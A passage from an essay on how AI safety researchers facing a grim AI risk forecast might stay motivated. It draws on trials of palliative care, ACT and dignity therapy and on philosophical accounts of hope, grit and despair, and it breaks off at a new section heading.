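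The most relevant measure here is valued action, or how far patients did what mattered to them. The estimated gain was 0.62, but the margin of error ran from a small loss to a very large gain. The trials therefore provide fairly good evidence that ACT can make people with a grim prognosis feel better, but it is unclear whether those people then do more of what they value.

*Acceptance and commitment therapy improves the quality of life* (Song, Shari and colleagues, 2026) reports from a randomised trial that ACT improved breast cancer patients' lives by making them feel less helpless. That would matter for AI researchers if it extended to them, but patients can feel less helpless about their lives without believing they can cure the cancer.

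### Work that people expect to fail

None of these trials tested whether ACT keeps people effective when they expect their work to fail. The refugees and patients had to live with something terrible, the call-centre workers had jobs they could do, and the students who held their hands in cold water knew the discomfort would end.

People who care for the dying aren't a close match for people working on AI risk, because a hospice nurse isn't trying to stop patients from dying, so a death doesn't mean that the nurse has failed. There is also less research on these staff than on patients. *Acceptance and Commitment Therapy (ACT) for people with advanced progressive illness*, a research review, found three papers on staff and 15 on patients.

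A direct test would be fairly easy to design. Researchers with a high p(doom) could get either ACT or an equally long course of something else, such as CBT or ordinary coaching. A year later, colleagues could judge their work without knowing who had received which. The experimenters would also need to count how many people had left the field and ask them whether they had wanted to leave. They should compare each person's p(doom) with the one they gave at the start, since it would not count in ACT's favor if people worked happily because they had stopped believing in the danger.

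## Is a terminal diagnosis a good model?

Some people who expect an AI catastrophe think of it as a terminal illness. In *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom*, Bloom compares his feeling to having a loved one who will die within an uncertain but small number of years. Nobody knows of an effective treatment, though he might find or even invent an experimental one. In this comparison, Bloom, his baby daughter and everyone else are also patients.

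In 2021 a LessWrong commenter proposed "civilizational hospice". Hospice care keeps people comfortable once doctors have stopped trying to cure them, usually in their last six months. The commenter didn't know whether Yudkowsky's pessimism was right but asked what would follow if it were. One answer was to make civilisation's last years as comfortable as possible, for example by preventing deaths from malaria. Another, perhaps partly a joke, was to encourage some less terrible catastrophe, so that no AI could fill the universe with suffering. If the pessimism were wrong, that would destroy a civilisation that wasn't doomed.

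Ladish disliked "dying with dignity" because it made him think of a patient who has stopped fighting. But patients can receive most palliative care while their doctors are still trying to extend their lives. It treats pain, other symptoms and distress in seriously ill people and helps them make decisions. Hospice is the part of palliative care that comes at the end of life.

### Hoping and preparing at once

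*Hope for the Best, and Prepare for the Worst* (Back, Arnold and Quill, 2003) gives the example of Mr J., a 40-year-old father of two. His lung cancer has spread, and two kinds of chemotherapy have failed. He begs his doctor not to give up on him, and she offers an experimental treatment. She knows that a third attempt rarely helps patients like him, but she doesn't want to destroy his hope by talking about death.

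Back and colleagues think Mr J.'s doctor can tell him both that she hopes the treatment works and that they should prepare in case it doesn't. He takes this to mean that she is giving up on him. She explains that she says it to all her seriously ill patients, and later asks what makes preparing so hard to think about. He is worried that his wife won't cope. They can do something about that whether or not the treatment works.

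The advice also applies to patients who only prepare. A woman whose breast cancer has reached her bones is terrified of dying in pain. Her doctor can promise good pain control and also invite her to hope to be there when her first grandchild is born in three months.

Back and colleagues admitted that some patients may not want to live with both attitudes at once, and that some cultures consider it cruel to talk openly about death. They also knew of no study that had tested whether the approach improved patients' survival or quality of life.

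The comparison fits the way many dying people think. They go back and forth between planning to live and preparing to die, a state that the psychiatrist Avery Weisman called "middle knowledge". According to Back and colleagues, most patients don't go in order through the five stages of dying that another psychiatrist, Elisabeth Kübler-Ross, described in 1969: denial, anger, bargaining, depression and acceptance. People have since applied the stages to grief of every kind, often as a sequence that everyone should complete.

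Sarah, who works as if AI is moving fast and only a few years are left but lives as if change will be slow, sounds much like these patients. By this account, her habit is an ordinary way to live with a bad prognosis, though she called it a form of denial. A researcher who felt calm about AI last month and is furious today hasn't gone back to an earlier stage, either.

### Does frank talk make patients depressed?

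Doctors use the term "prognostic awareness" for a patient's understanding of how long they are likely to live. Many patients have little of it. Between 2002 and 2008, researchers interviewed people with advanced cancer at clinics in four American states, then analysed the 332 who later died, half of them within 4.4 months of the interview. At the interview, only 38% acknowledged that their illness was terminal, although 73% wanted to know their life expectancy.

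The researchers also asked whether patients had talked with their doctor about the care they would want if they were dying, and 123 said yes. The table compares them with the 209 who said no.

| | Had talked about it | Had not |
|---|---|---|
| Major depression | 8.3% | 5.8% |
| Acknowledged that the illness was terminal | 52.9% | 28.7% |
| Preferred comfort to a longer life | 85.4% | 70.0% |
| Intensive care in the last week of life | 4.1% | 12.4% |
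| Ventilator in the last week of life | 1.6% | 11.0% |

The difference in depression could easily be due to chance, but only 22 patients had major depression, so the study can't rule out a harmful effect. After adjustment for other differences between the groups, the results are consistent with patients who had talked about dying having anywhere from about half to more than three times the odds of depression. More reassuringly, these patients were not significantly more sad, worried or terrified than the others.

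The researchers did not assign patients to have the conversation, so those who already preferred comfort may have been the ones who raised the subject. The researchers also asked about mood and about the conversation in the same interview, so they would have missed any distress that had already passed.

The conversations were about what the patient wanted, and they included a doctor who could help arrange it. Patients seem to value this support as well as the facts. The national survey *Preparing for the End of Life* found that patients, families and care providers agreed it was important for patients to know what to expect physically, to name someone who could make decisions for them, and to know that their doctor was comfortable talking about death. Someone who reads on a forum that a famous researcher gives humanity a 1% chance gets a forecast, but no conversation about what they want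 and no one to help arrange it.

### Support that starts before hope runs out

Temel, Greer and colleagues (2010), in *Early Palliative Care for Patients with Metastatic Non–Small-Cell Lung Cancer*, tested whether palliative care helps when it starts soon after diagnosis. They recruited 151 patients at a Boston hospital, all of whom received normal cancer treatment. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to also see a palliative care doctor or nurse at least once a month to discuss symptoms, goals and treatment decisions.

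Twelve weeks later, 16% of the patients with early palliative care had symptoms of depression, compared with 38% of the others. About the same share of each group had started antidepressants, so drugs don't explain the difference. Anxiety was about equally common in both groups. Among patients who died during the study, 33% of those with early palliative care had received aggressive treatment at the end, compared with 54% of the others. Yet the patients with early palliative care typically lived longer (a median of 11.6 months compared with 8.9).

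The extra months are the least certain result because, as Land (2011) pointed out, Temel and colleagues hadn't designed the trial to measure survival. According to *Individualized approach to palliative care integration*, a later trial also found a difference in survival, with 63% of patients who got palliative care within about two months of diagnosis alive after a year, compared with 48% of those who got it at least three months after diagnosis. Some of the benefit for depression may have come from the attention, since everyone knew who was getting the extra care and the other patients had no equivalent monthly visit.

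By 2012 the American Society of Clinical Oncology was recommending palliative care early and alongside life-extending treatment, according to *Palliative care models for patients living with advanced cancer*. Many patients still don't get it, so researchers have looked for easier ways to provide it. *Highlights of ASCO 2024* describes a trial by Temel and colleagues in which 1,250 lung cancer patients had palliative care appointments either remotely or in person. After 24 weeks, quality of life was equally good in both groups.

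Part of this benefit probably came from treating pain and breathlessness, symptoms that researchers worried about AI don't have. A talking therapy is a closer comparison. In *Managing Cancer and Living Meaningfully (CALM)*, Rodin, Lo and colleagues (2018) tested one with 305 patients at a Toronto cancer centre who could expect to live another 12 to 18 months. They offered half the patients the therapy, usually three to six sessions over three to six months. The sessions covered the patients' symptoms and dealings with doctors, their relationships and sense of who they were, what gave their lives meaning, and death.

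The therapy reduced symptoms of depression by 0.23 standard deviations after three months and 0.29 after six, compared with usual care. At six months, the average patient offered the therapy was less depressed than about 61% of those given usual care. That is a small effect, and this trial too had no comparison group that got equal attention. But patients who weren't depressed at the start were less likely to become so in the first three months, and after six months the therapy group felt better prepared for the end of life. The therapy eased fear of death only in people who began with moderate fear, and didn't detectably help those who were most afraid.

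*Psychotherapeutic Approach for Advanced Illness* cites a large trial in which cognitive behavioural therapy did not relieve depression in people with advanced disease.

### What dignity therapy does

Dignity therapy is a treatment for dying patients. In a conversation of about an hour, a therapist asks a patient about their life, what they are proud of, what they still need to say to the people they love, and what they hope for those people. The therapist then edits the transcript and reads it back to the patient, who leaves the finished document to whomever they choose.

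In *Effect of Dignity Therapy on Distress and End-of-Life Experience*, Chochinov and colleagues (2011) randomly assigned 441 patients in Canada, the United States and Australia to dignity therapy, standard palliative care, or conversations with a nurse about their illness and present concerns. Doctors expected all of them to die within six months. Many died or became too ill to continue, which left 326 for the analysis.

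Dignity therapy did not reduce distress more than the alternatives. The researchers measured depression, anxiety, hopelessness, suffering, the wish to die and much else, and found no significant difference on any measure. They attributed this to the patients having little distress to reduce. On average, patients began the trial with a will to live of about 9 out of 10 and rated depression as less than a slight problem.

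Patients did like the therapy. Afterwards they rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives average scores from Chochinov and colleagues.

| The treatment... | Dignity therapy | Standard care | Talks about the present |
|---|---|---|---|
| has been helpful to me | 4.23 | 3.50 | 3.72 |
| has helped or will help my family | 3.93 | 3.20 | 3.29 |
| has increased my sense of dignity | 3.52 | 3.09 | 3.11 |
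| has helped me accept the way things are | 3.39 | 3.31 | 3.19 |
| has increased my will to live | 2.94 | 2.76 | 2.92 |

The first three differences are statistically significant, though patients who have just received a personal document may rate it generously. The acceptance scores barely differ, so patients evidently didn't have to feel more resigned to feel more dignified.

Later trials haven't settled whether the therapy relieves distress. *Effects of dignity therapy on psychological distress and wellbeing* dealt with the earlier problem by recruiting 68 patients who were all already distressed. Distress stayed level in those who had the therapy and rose in those who didn't. *Dignity Therapy Helps Terminally Ill Patients Maintain a Sense of Peace* (Iani, De Vincenzo and colleagues, 2020) also reported a benefit. But a trial with 45 patients, described in *The Present State of Existential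 Interventions Within Palliative Care*, found no improvement in distress about dignity. *Evaluating the impact of early dignity therapy on quality of life* recently summarized the findings on quality of life and well-being as mixed.

This kind of dignity has little to do with Yudkowsky's. A patient gets it from being known and valued, and can have plenty of it without improving their odds. Yudkowsky's change of goal is closer to something a hospital chaplain describes in *Truth telling and hope not mutually exclusive at end of life*. When a cure is unlikely, the chaplain gently helps patients turn their hope towards dignity, relief from suffering and a sense of wholeness. Patients can still hope for a cure.

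### Patients who want to keep fighting

Some doctors share Ladish's dislike of the word "dignity". One hospital doctor has complained that hospices and campaigners for euthanasia have tied dignity to accepting death, so that a patient who wants every possible treatment can seem greedy. The doctor's hospital was trying to cure two people in their eighties of oesophageal cancer, though a hospice might have encouraged them to accept death gracefully. The doctor also recalled a palliative care physician who developed fatal breast cancer, refused hospice care, and wondered whether she had been giving up on her patients too soon.

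In this doctor's experience, people accept death in two ways. Some know they are going to die but fight for as long as they can and will try any experimental drug. Others decide they have suffered enough and would rather make the most of the time left. Yudkowsky wanted his readers to act like the first group, but Ladish thought he was inviting them to join the second.

The complaint about pressure is fair, since a patient's dignity shouldn't depend on agreeing with the staff. But the doctor goes too far in claiming, without evidence, that resignation shortens life. Temel's patients had less aggressive treatment at the end and didn't die sooner. The doctor also argues that it makes sense to hope for survival, however small the chance, because nobody can tell which patients will survive. Even if hope does no harm, treatment has side effects. A drug that has a 1% chance of working and ruins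 a person's last good month is a much worse bet than an equally unpleasant one that works 80% of the time.

### Where the comparison fails

A doctor's prognosis is based on what happened to many similar patients, but it can still be badly wrong about one person. Doctors gave the patients in the dignity therapy trial six months at most, but about a quarter of them lived for nearly eight months or longer. Forecasts of AI catastrophe have no such record to draw on. A commenter on Bloom's guide found the analogy with cancer odd because nothing like this has ever happened, no physical law settles the outcome, and experts are far from agreeing.

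Another reader argued that such a number is subjective, so people shouldn't live as if they knew it was right. Bloom replied that a personal estimate can still be a good reason to act, since someone who thinks a tasty drink is 90% likely to be poison will leave it alone. He is right, but giving up on a cure is harder to justify on a rough guess than refusing a drink. Doctors can recommend stopping chemotherapy because they have seen it fail in similar patients, but we have no record of other civilisations trying an AI treaty.

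Most estimates of p(doom) don't resemble a terminal diagnosis. Someone whose estimate is 20% is closer to a patient with early Hodgkin's disease, a cancer that kills untreated patients but that doctors can cure about 80% of the time. Such a patient has good reason to be frightened but would be unlikely to consider hospice.

Extinction would also leave no survivors. Dignity therapy produces a document for people who will outlive the patient, and in an earlier study, 78% of relatives said it comforted them in their grief. After extinction, nobody would be left to read such a document, or the tombstone on which Yudkowsky wanted humanity to look better. Bloom feels this loss keenly because he can't console himself that the people and things he cares about will carry on. Only the parts of the therapy that matter in the present still apply, such as telling people what they mean to you. Bloom's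 wife has written their daughter a letter in which she doesn't promise a long future but hopes to give her a good childhood and "a house filled with love".

The biggest difference from a terminal illness is that people are building AI and could stop, whereas a tumour grows whatever anyone decides. Bloom writes that the world is doomed only because people "were incapable of not doing something". One reader answered that humanity's institutions were never up to the task, so the outcome was settled long ago. Bloom thought he would be less pessimistic with another fifty years to work on the problem, which would make buying time a kind of treatment.

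The commenter who proposed civilizational hospice agreed that a year's delay would be worth a lot, but wanted hospice to become the focus once delay was impossible, and perhaps earlier. Yet delay can be worth pursuing even when it looks almost impossible. Suppose everyone will die in ten years, and a campaign has a one-in-a-million chance of postponing this by one year. With 8.3 billion people alive, the campaign is worth 8,300 years of life in expectation. A malaria charity would have to save 830 children to match it, since each child would live only ten more years. If everyone who might campaign for a delay decides that it can't happen, they help make it impossible, whereas a patient who despairs of a cure doesn't make the cancer worse.

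Patients also decide only for themselves. Nobody can enter humanity into hospice on behalf of billions of people who haven't accepted the diagnosis.

### What carries over

The case for early support doesn't depend on how accurate the prognosis is. Temel and colleagues offered help without waiting for patients to become depressed or abandon treatment, and Rodin's therapy seems to have kept some patients from becoming depressed. An AI safety organisation could similarly give new researchers regular time with a counsellor from their first month, instead of waiting for them to burn out. It could offer the same help to optimists and pessimists, and neither would have to stop working.

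Frank talk probably carries over too, if the listener wants it. Roughly a quarter of the cancer patients did not say they wanted to know their life expectancy. A senior researcher could therefore ask a worried student whether they want to hear another p(doom) before offering one. The student may really be worried about whether to finish a degree or how to tell their parents, as Mr J. was worried about his wife.

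Hoping for the best while preparing for the worst makes even more sense for AI than for cancer. Writing a will does nothing to Mr J.'s tumour, but a researcher who hopes for a treaty can prepare for its failure by developing better ways to detect a dangerous model, which might prevent the catastrophe even without a treaty.

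## Is it reasonable to act with little hope of success?

A researcher who hopes for a treaty and prepares for its failure may still wonder whether it makes sense to spend a career on work that probably won't succeed. Some philosophers and writers reply that an action can be worth doing whether or not it succeeds. Others think success matters, and ask how a person can reasonably keep going when it is unlikely.

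### Aiming well

Epictetus, who taught Stoic philosophy in the early second century, distinguished what is up to us, such as our judgments, desires and choices, from what isn't, such as our health, property and reputation. The *Handbook*, a student's summary of his teaching, begins with this distinction. Epictetus thought that anyone who sets their heart on things outside their control will be frustrated.

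In *On Ends*, which Cicero wrote in 45 BC, a Stoic speaker gives the example of an archer whose ultimate aim is to do everything he can to shoot straight. He tries to hit the target, but if he shoots well and a gust of wind blows the arrow off course, he has still achieved his aim. Sabien similarly advises people to judge themselves by their effort.

Plutarch, a critic of the Stoics, found it absurd that, on their view, an archer would do all he could just to have done so, and not to hit the target. The archer's goal can affect what he does. Suppose he has the last arrow and a better archer stands next to him. He hands over the arrow if he wants somebody to hit the target, but keeps it if he cares only about his own shooting. Safety researchers face a similar choice when another team could make better use of their funding.

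A Stoic could answer that shooting well includes knowing when to give the arrow to someone more likely to hit the target. That is a good answer, but although the Stoic standard can console the archer after a miss, he still has to keep estimating who has the best odds.

The Stoics also accepted defeat more fully than most of the essayists do. Epictetus quotes an earlier Stoic, Chrysippus, who said he would seek health as long as he didn't know what was coming, but would want to be ill if he knew he was fated to be. This makes sense for someone who believes a benevolent providence runs the world. A person who expects an AI to kill everyone has no such reason to welcome that outcome.

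Seneca, another Stoic, distrusted hope as much as fear because both come from worrying about the future. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hope* (2017) quotes his remark that the two march together "like a prisoner and the escort he is handcuffed to". Mayer, who advised people to stop grasping at hope, would probably agree, though he still wanted to prevent doom.

### Worth in the struggle

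In Greek myth, the gods condemn Sisyphus to push a rock up a mountain forever, and it rolls back down every time. Albert Camus used him as a picture of human life in *The Myth of Sisyphus* (1942). Sisyphus knows that his work is futile. Camus thought this awareness put him above his fate, and concluded that "one must imagine Sisyphus happy."

Camus rejected hope for an afterlife and distrusted hope in a great cause. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought such hopes distract people from the life they have now, and that movements promising a perfect society tend towards dictatorship. He wanted people to face death without making peace with it. He admitted that living without hope is nearly impossible.

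Camus's novel *The Plague* (1947) is a closer model for AI safety than the myth of Sisyphus, in which nobody gets hurt when the rock rolls down. Its hero, Dr Rieux, treats the sick in a town that the authorities have sealed off. When a friend tells him that his victories will never last, Rieux agrees that the plague means never-ending defeat for him, but sees no reason to stop. He says he is acting out of common decency, which in his case means doing his job. After a new serum fails to save a magistrate's young son, he keeps treating other people.

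Rieux can't defeat death, but he can ease one patient's pain or keep one family from catching the disease. Much alignment research offers no such partial success. A method that would have made a dangerous system slightly safer helps nobody if everyone dies anyway. Work that delays catastrophe is more like Rieux's, since even a short delay helps people.

Some readers of the AI essays look to older stories about courage. One comment under Mayer's essay opens with lines that call for "more proud the spirit as our power lessens". They come from *The Homecoming of Beorhtnoth Beorhthelm's Son* (1953), J. R. R. Tolkien's short verse play adapting *The Battle of Maldon*, an Old English poem about an English defeat by Vikings in 991. In the poem, after the English leader Byrhtnoth dies, an old retainer tells the remaining men that their courage must grow as their strength fails. Tolkien added two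 lines about not wavering "though doom shall come and dark conquer". In his play, a young man speaks them half asleep, and his older companion calls them heathenish.

Tolkien discussed this kind of courage in a 1936 lecture on *Beowulf*. In Norse myth, the gods will fight the monsters in a last battle and lose. Tolkien quoted the scholar W. P. Ker, who wrote that the gods "think that defeat no refutation". Losing doesn't show that they fought on the wrong side, even if they never had a chance. This idea could therefore comfort the most extreme pessimist about AI.

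Tolkien also saw how admiration for doomed courage can go wrong. The Vikings at Maldon could reach the English only by a narrow causeway, and Byrhtnoth let them cross to make the fight even. In an essay published with the play, Tolkien blames the decision on pride. He admired the men who stayed to die, since they'd had no say in it. But Byrhtnoth had a country to defend, and Tolkien thought he was wrong to treat the battle as a sporting contest. The head of a safety team would make the same mistake by refusing a dull compromise because a last stand seemed nobler.

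### Hope without optimism

The Czech playwright and dissident Václav Havel discussed hope in interviews from the mid-1980s, when the communist government still looked secure. In the interviews, published in English as *Disturbing the Peace*, he described hope as the certainty that something makes sense "regardless of how it turns out", not the conviction that it will turn out well. He defended a petition that had failed to free political prisoners, because the prisoners later said it had meant a great deal to them.

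Havel's attitude is easy to admire because he became president when communism fell in 1989, but the hope he described would have been just as reasonable if he had died in prison. This kind of hope suits actions such as Coxon's public resignation from Anthropic, since an honest warning can be worth giving even if nobody listens. It is less helpful to someone building a tool to detect deceptive models, because building one makes little sense if it doesn't work or nobody uses it.

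The literary critic Terry Eagleton sets a stricter standard in *Hope without Optimism* (2015): people who hope should be able to point to features of the situation that make their hope credible. He regards optimism as a matter of temperament, and a cheerful temperament is no evidence about the future. Ladish, who hoped for outs he couldn't yet name, would probably have to be more specific to meet Eagleton's standard.

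Jonathan Lear's *Radical Hope* (2006) is about people who couldn't say specifically what they hoped for. The Crow, a people of the northern Great Plains, had built their idea of a good life around hunting buffalo and fighting rival tribes. By the 1880s the buffalo were gone and the Crow were living on a reservation. Their chief, Plenty Coups, later said that after the buffalo went away "nothing happened". Lear takes him to mean that the Crow could no longer succeed or fail by the standards they had lived by.

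As a boy, Plenty Coups had dreamed of a storm that knocked down every tree in a forest except one, the home of a chickadee, a bird that listens and learns from others. The elders concluded that the old way of life would end but that the Crow could survive if they too learned from others. Lear calls this hope radical because Plenty Coups trusted that something good would emerge without being able to say what it would be.

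This resembles Yudkowsky's advice to prepare for a miracle that nobody can describe in advance. It also fits people who think AI will leave them alive but make their profession or plans meaningless. However, the Crow could discover a new way of living well only because some of them survived, and extinction would leave nobody to do that.

### What separates hope from despair?

Academic philosophers usually start from what they call the standard account of hope. In J. P. Day's version, a person hopes for something if they wish for it and think it has some probability, however small. An optimist, by contrast, thinks the outcome is likely. By this definition, someone with a p(doom) of 99% can consistently hope that humanity survives.

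The standard definition of hope is too broad, because it also fits people in despair. Two researchers might want equally badly for humanity to survive and both put the chance at 5%, yet one is hopeful and the other despairs. Under the standard definition, both are hoping. Dentsoras (2026) adds that the definition also counts attitudes such as plain expectation as hope.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several attempts to explain what separates hope from despair. Meirav thinks it is the person's view of whatever the outcome depends on, such as nature, fate or God. People hope if they see that outside factor as good, and despair if they don't. On this view, the despairing researcher might have lost faith in governments. But people hope to win lotteries, which are neither good nor bad, and they can hope for change under a government they think is wicked.

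Andrew Chignell thinks hopeful and despairing researchers differ in what they attend to: the hopeful one tends to focus on the fact that survival is possible, and the despairing one on how improbable it is. This seems closer to the truth. It also explains how Ladish could draw motivation from thinking about a good future without changing his probabilities. On Chignell's account, neither researcher is wrong about the odds, so one could move from despair to hope without self-deception. But a person who dwells on the possibility of success may be slow to notice signs of failure.

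Philosophers disagree about how likely an outcome must be for hoping for it to be reasonable. Day set no minimum. Moellendorf, in *Hope and Reasons*, argues that people may hope only if they have adequate reasons, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists him among those who think the outcome must be probable to some degree. Blöser and Stahl, in *Fundamental Hope and Practical Identity*, argue that a few hopes are reasonable because they help hold a person's identity together, whether or not they are useful. A parent's hope that their child will grow up might be one. Its role in the parent's identity could be a good reason to keep hoping, but it wouldn't make any particular plan for saving the child a good one.

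### Acting as if the odds were better

Pettit (2004), in *Hope and Its Place in Mind*, gives hope a more active role by comparing it to precaution. People renovating a house often hear that they should budget $110,000 if the builder quotes $100,000. They can still believe the quote, but they don't base their other decisions on it, because running out of money would be so bad.

Pettit thinks hope works the same way in the opposite direction. Some people lose heart and stop trying when they see how unlikely success is. They can protect themselves by acting as if success were certain or had a good chance, which also keeps them steady when the evidence shifts from day to day. Many people find a 10% chance so depressing that they put in less effort, and their chance falls below 10%. Pettit writes that hope lets them "give success the 10 percent chance it really has".

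Pettit recommends acting on an encouraging assumption exactly when the evidence is discouraging. This conflicts with Yudkowsky's rule against living in a comfortable improbability, an unlikely assumption that people adopt because planning without it feels hopeless. Pettit denies that this is self-deception, since hopeful people can openly admit what they are doing. But Yudkowsky objects to plans built on such assumptions as well as to false beliefs, and a plan can be bad even if the person making it is honest about the odds.

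Precaution is also safer than hope. A homeowner who budgets $110,000 for work that costs $100,000 has $10,000 left over, but a researcher who acts as if a method will work may neglect a better one. Suppose that with full effort, method A has a 10% chance of success and method B has 15%, while half-hearted effort on A has only a 4% chance. If the researcher has already chosen A for good reasons, hope can help them give it full effort, which adds six percentage points to their chance of success. But if they treat A as a good bet while still choosing, they may never switch to B, which would have given them a chance five points higher.

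People can therefore follow both Pettit's advice and Yudkowsky's rule if they use honest odds to choose a project and rely on hope to keep working on it. Pettit doesn't make this distinction. He says hopeful people may ask others not to recite the evidence, because hearing it might make them lose hope. That request is understandable from a patient or a couple trying to save their relationship, but it would be alarming from someone whose job is to find out whether a safety method fails.

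Pettit's argument is stronger when people have to act together. Each member of a group may doubt that the others will do their part, and if everyone waits for proof, nobody starts. Pettit thinks groups often get past this by openly agreeing to act as if everyone will contribute. Governments negotiating a halt to AI development might need to do the same. Acting on the assumption that others will contribute can help make it true, whereas acting as if an alignment method works doesn't make the method any better. Governments would still need ways to catch cheating.

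### Taking the odds as they are

Martin (2013), in *How We Hope*, argues that to hope for something is to treat certain feelings, plans and imaginings about it as justified. She thinks hopeful people usually take the chances as they are and consider them good enough to try, whereas Pettit thinks they act as if the chances were higher.

Her main example is two patients with advanced cancer, Alan and Bess, who join a trial of an experimental drug. Both know it has a 1% chance of helping them, and they want a cure equally badly. Alan says he joined to help future patients, while Bess says she joined for the 1% chance. The standard account can't explain why Bess seems to hope so much more than Alan.

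For Martin, hope involves two further steps. The person first decides that the probability is high enough for some hopeful activity, such as making plans, daydreaming or feeling optimistic. They then treat their desire for the outcome as a reason to do it. What counts as high enough can vary with the activity and the person, depending on their other goals. Bess might decide that a 1% chance is enough for her to imagine next summer but not to cancel her will.

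This account suits AI safety better than Pettit's because it doesn't require anyone to treat a chance of success as higher than they believe it is. A researcher who gives their project a 1% chance can decide that this justifies running the next experiment but not telling the government that the problem is under control. They would be following Yudkowsky's rule and still have hope. Alan's motive is harder to apply to AI safety. He can expect other patients to benefit from the trial after he dies, but if a last attempt at alignment fails, there may be nobody left to learn from it.

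In an earlier paper, *Hopes and Dreams* (2010), Martin argues that hope's basic motivating force is just that of a desire the person endorses. Fantasies can add to this, particularly if people picture themselves doing something and not just receiving good news. But she warns that hope can make people complacent, which fits Oettingen's finding that daydreaming about success doesn't by itself strengthen commitment.

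Stonestreet's review of *How We Hope* raises the problem of unwilling hope. Alan might say that he can't help hoping for a cure, even though he thinks he shouldn't. That is hard to explain if hoping means judging that the odds justify it. Michael Milona and Katie Stockdale have made a similar objection and describe hope as more like a feeling. If they are right, a researcher may go on hoping for a treaty after deciding that it isn't worth planning for, and this does no harm as long as the feeling doesn't affect the budget.

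Stonestreet also explains why Martin thinks a hope like Plenty Coups's is unusually secure. Plenty Coups couldn't picture the good life he hoped for, so he couldn't watch it become less likely, and nothing that happened could clearly disappoint him. This may worry people who want their expectations to follow the evidence, because somebody waiting for an unspecified breakthrough in alignment could wait until the world ends without ever having grounds to reconsider. Bensinger's advice to list plausible miracles and the signs of each guards against this.

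### When is grit rational?

People often give up on a difficult goal because they stop believing they can reach it, not because they lack willpower or have stopped caring. Morton and Paul (2019), in *Grit*, ask how a reasonable person could persevere after setbacks that really are evidence of failure. They don't recommend ignoring the evidence, because people need it to improve and because quitting is sometimes right.

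They argue that commitment can change how much evidence a person needs before revising their expectations. A student choosing between physics and English might reasonably drop English after one disastrous grade. Once the student has committed to physics, one bad exam shouldn't be enough to make them drop it. The student should still take the exam seriously by studying differently and keeping track of further results. If bad results pile up, the student should lower their expectations sharply.

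Suppose a researcher gives a method a 30% chance of working and would switch projects if the chance fell below 20%. An experiment then fails, which halves the odds. Someone who updated at once would put the chance at about 18% and switch, but the researcher waits for stronger evidence. If a second experiment also halved the odds, the chance would fall to about 10%, and the researcher would then switch too. If it doubled the odds instead, the chance would return to 30%, and the researcher would still be working on the method.

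Many LessWrong users would object that if the evidence supports 18%, the researcher should believe 18%. Morton and Paul reply that the evidence about a long project rarely supports just one number, so people can reasonably differ in how quickly they respond to it. They think people should first rule out ways of responding that lead to inaccurate beliefs, and may then choose among the rest partly for their practical benefits. This is plausible for research, where one failure can have many causes. But a researcher could get much the same benefit without accepting this controversial theory by writing down 18% and agreeing in advance to run two experiments before deciding.

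Morton and Paul object that Pettit's and Martin's accounts of hope require people to keep "two sets of books", one for what they believe and another for what they act on. People often have good reason to treat a ladder as unsafe even when they think it is probably sound, because a fall could injure them badly. Acting on a hope they think will probably fail is more like climbing a ladder they believe is broken. The objection is stronger against Pettit, because Martin's hopeful person can use the same 1% probability for both belief and action.

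They allow an exception if success would be worth far more than anything else the person could do, which is how pessimists in AI safety tend to see their work. They also note that most convincing examples of hope involve people with no good alternative, such as prisoners in concentration camps. A researcher who expects extinction may feel they have no alternative either, but can usually choose between several projects.

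The higher threshold doesn't help someone who is already convinced they will fail. Morton and Paul describe an adult who has never run a mile in under ten minutes and resolves to become a world-class runner. The resolution doesn't weaken the evidence the runner already had. Similarly, committing to alignment gives a researcher with good grounds for a p(doom) of 99.5% no reason to be more optimistic. To justify carrying on, they have to appeal to the enormous value of success or to some worth in the work itself.

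Whether it is reasonable to persist also depends on a person's circumstances. A psychologist described an organic chemistry course at Princeton that students needed for medical school. Advisers suggested that struggling students drop it and take it later or elsewhere. White and Asian students mostly did. Black students more often persisted, and many got low grades that hurt their chances of becoming doctors. Morton and Paul conclude that people who would be badly hurt by failing may do better to stay alert to bad news about their chances. By this reasoning, a student who has borrowed money to study machine learning should be more willing to quit than a well-paid researcher at an AI company.

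### Can despair be reasonable?

Most of these writers try to avoid despair, but Menges and Altehenger (2025) argue in *The Value of Climate Despair* that despair about the climate can have value. They don't claim that people should feel it. They describe despair as an intense and painful emotion in which a person thinks that something terrible has happened or very probably will, and they note that it often comes with a loss of motivation.

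Menges and Altehenger give the example of a woman from Kiritimati, a Pacific atoll, who expects rising seas to drive her from her home. They argue that her despair is an accurate response to a great loss, and that she grasps how bad the loss is more fully than if she had only judged, without emotion, that it was likely. Her despair also shows her and others what she cares about. They suggest more cautiously that despair might give people a pause to rethink their plans, as sadness seems to.

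Bloom's view that it is fitting to feel bad about the world is similar. But by this definition, despair about AI is fitting only if catastrophe is very likely. Somebody with a p(doom) of 15% has good reason to be afraid but not to despair. Somebody at 99% would have good reason to despair if their forecast were sound, but that is much harder to establish for AI than for a low-lying island.

Despair also doesn't always stop people from acting. Menges and Altehenger cite the sociologist Deborah Gould, who found that despair over dying friends and lovers came before and accompanied the growth of direct-action AIDS activism in the United States in the 1980s. They also cite three studies of supporters of racial equality or climate justice. In each, those who felt more political despair took part in more conventional action, such as voting, signing petitions and attending peaceful protests. This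 doesn't show that despair made them act, since people who care more about a cause probably both despair more and do more for it.

### What if there is no chance at all?

These views differ most when success is impossible or the person believes it is. The table shows what must be true, on each view, for action or hope to be reasonable.

| View | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Stoic archer | No chance of success to have acted well, but some chance to make the target worth choosing |
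| Camus's Sisyphus | No chance |
| Northern courage | No chance, but a cause worth defending |
| Havel | No chance, if the act makes sense anyway |
| Eagleton | Something in the situation that makes the hope credible |
| Lear | The possibility of some good future, even one that nobody can describe |
| Pettit | Any chance the person doesn't rule out |
| Martin | A chance high enough for the activity in question |
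| Morton and Paul | Belief that success is possible, and no compelling evidence that it is highly unlikely unless success is worth far more than the alternatives |

The views that don't require any chance of success give people good reasons to stay honest, keep their promises and look after one another to the end, but they can't help anyone choose between two alignment projects. If neither project could work, a researcher has no reason to prefer one and might as well spend the time with friends. If one has even a slightly better chance, the researcher has to go back to comparing odds.

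Martin's question also applies to a researcher who expects humanity to survive but thinks their own project has only a small chance of mattering. Whether that chance justifies another year of work depends partly on what else they could do with the year.

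## When does acceptance turn into giving up or recklessness?

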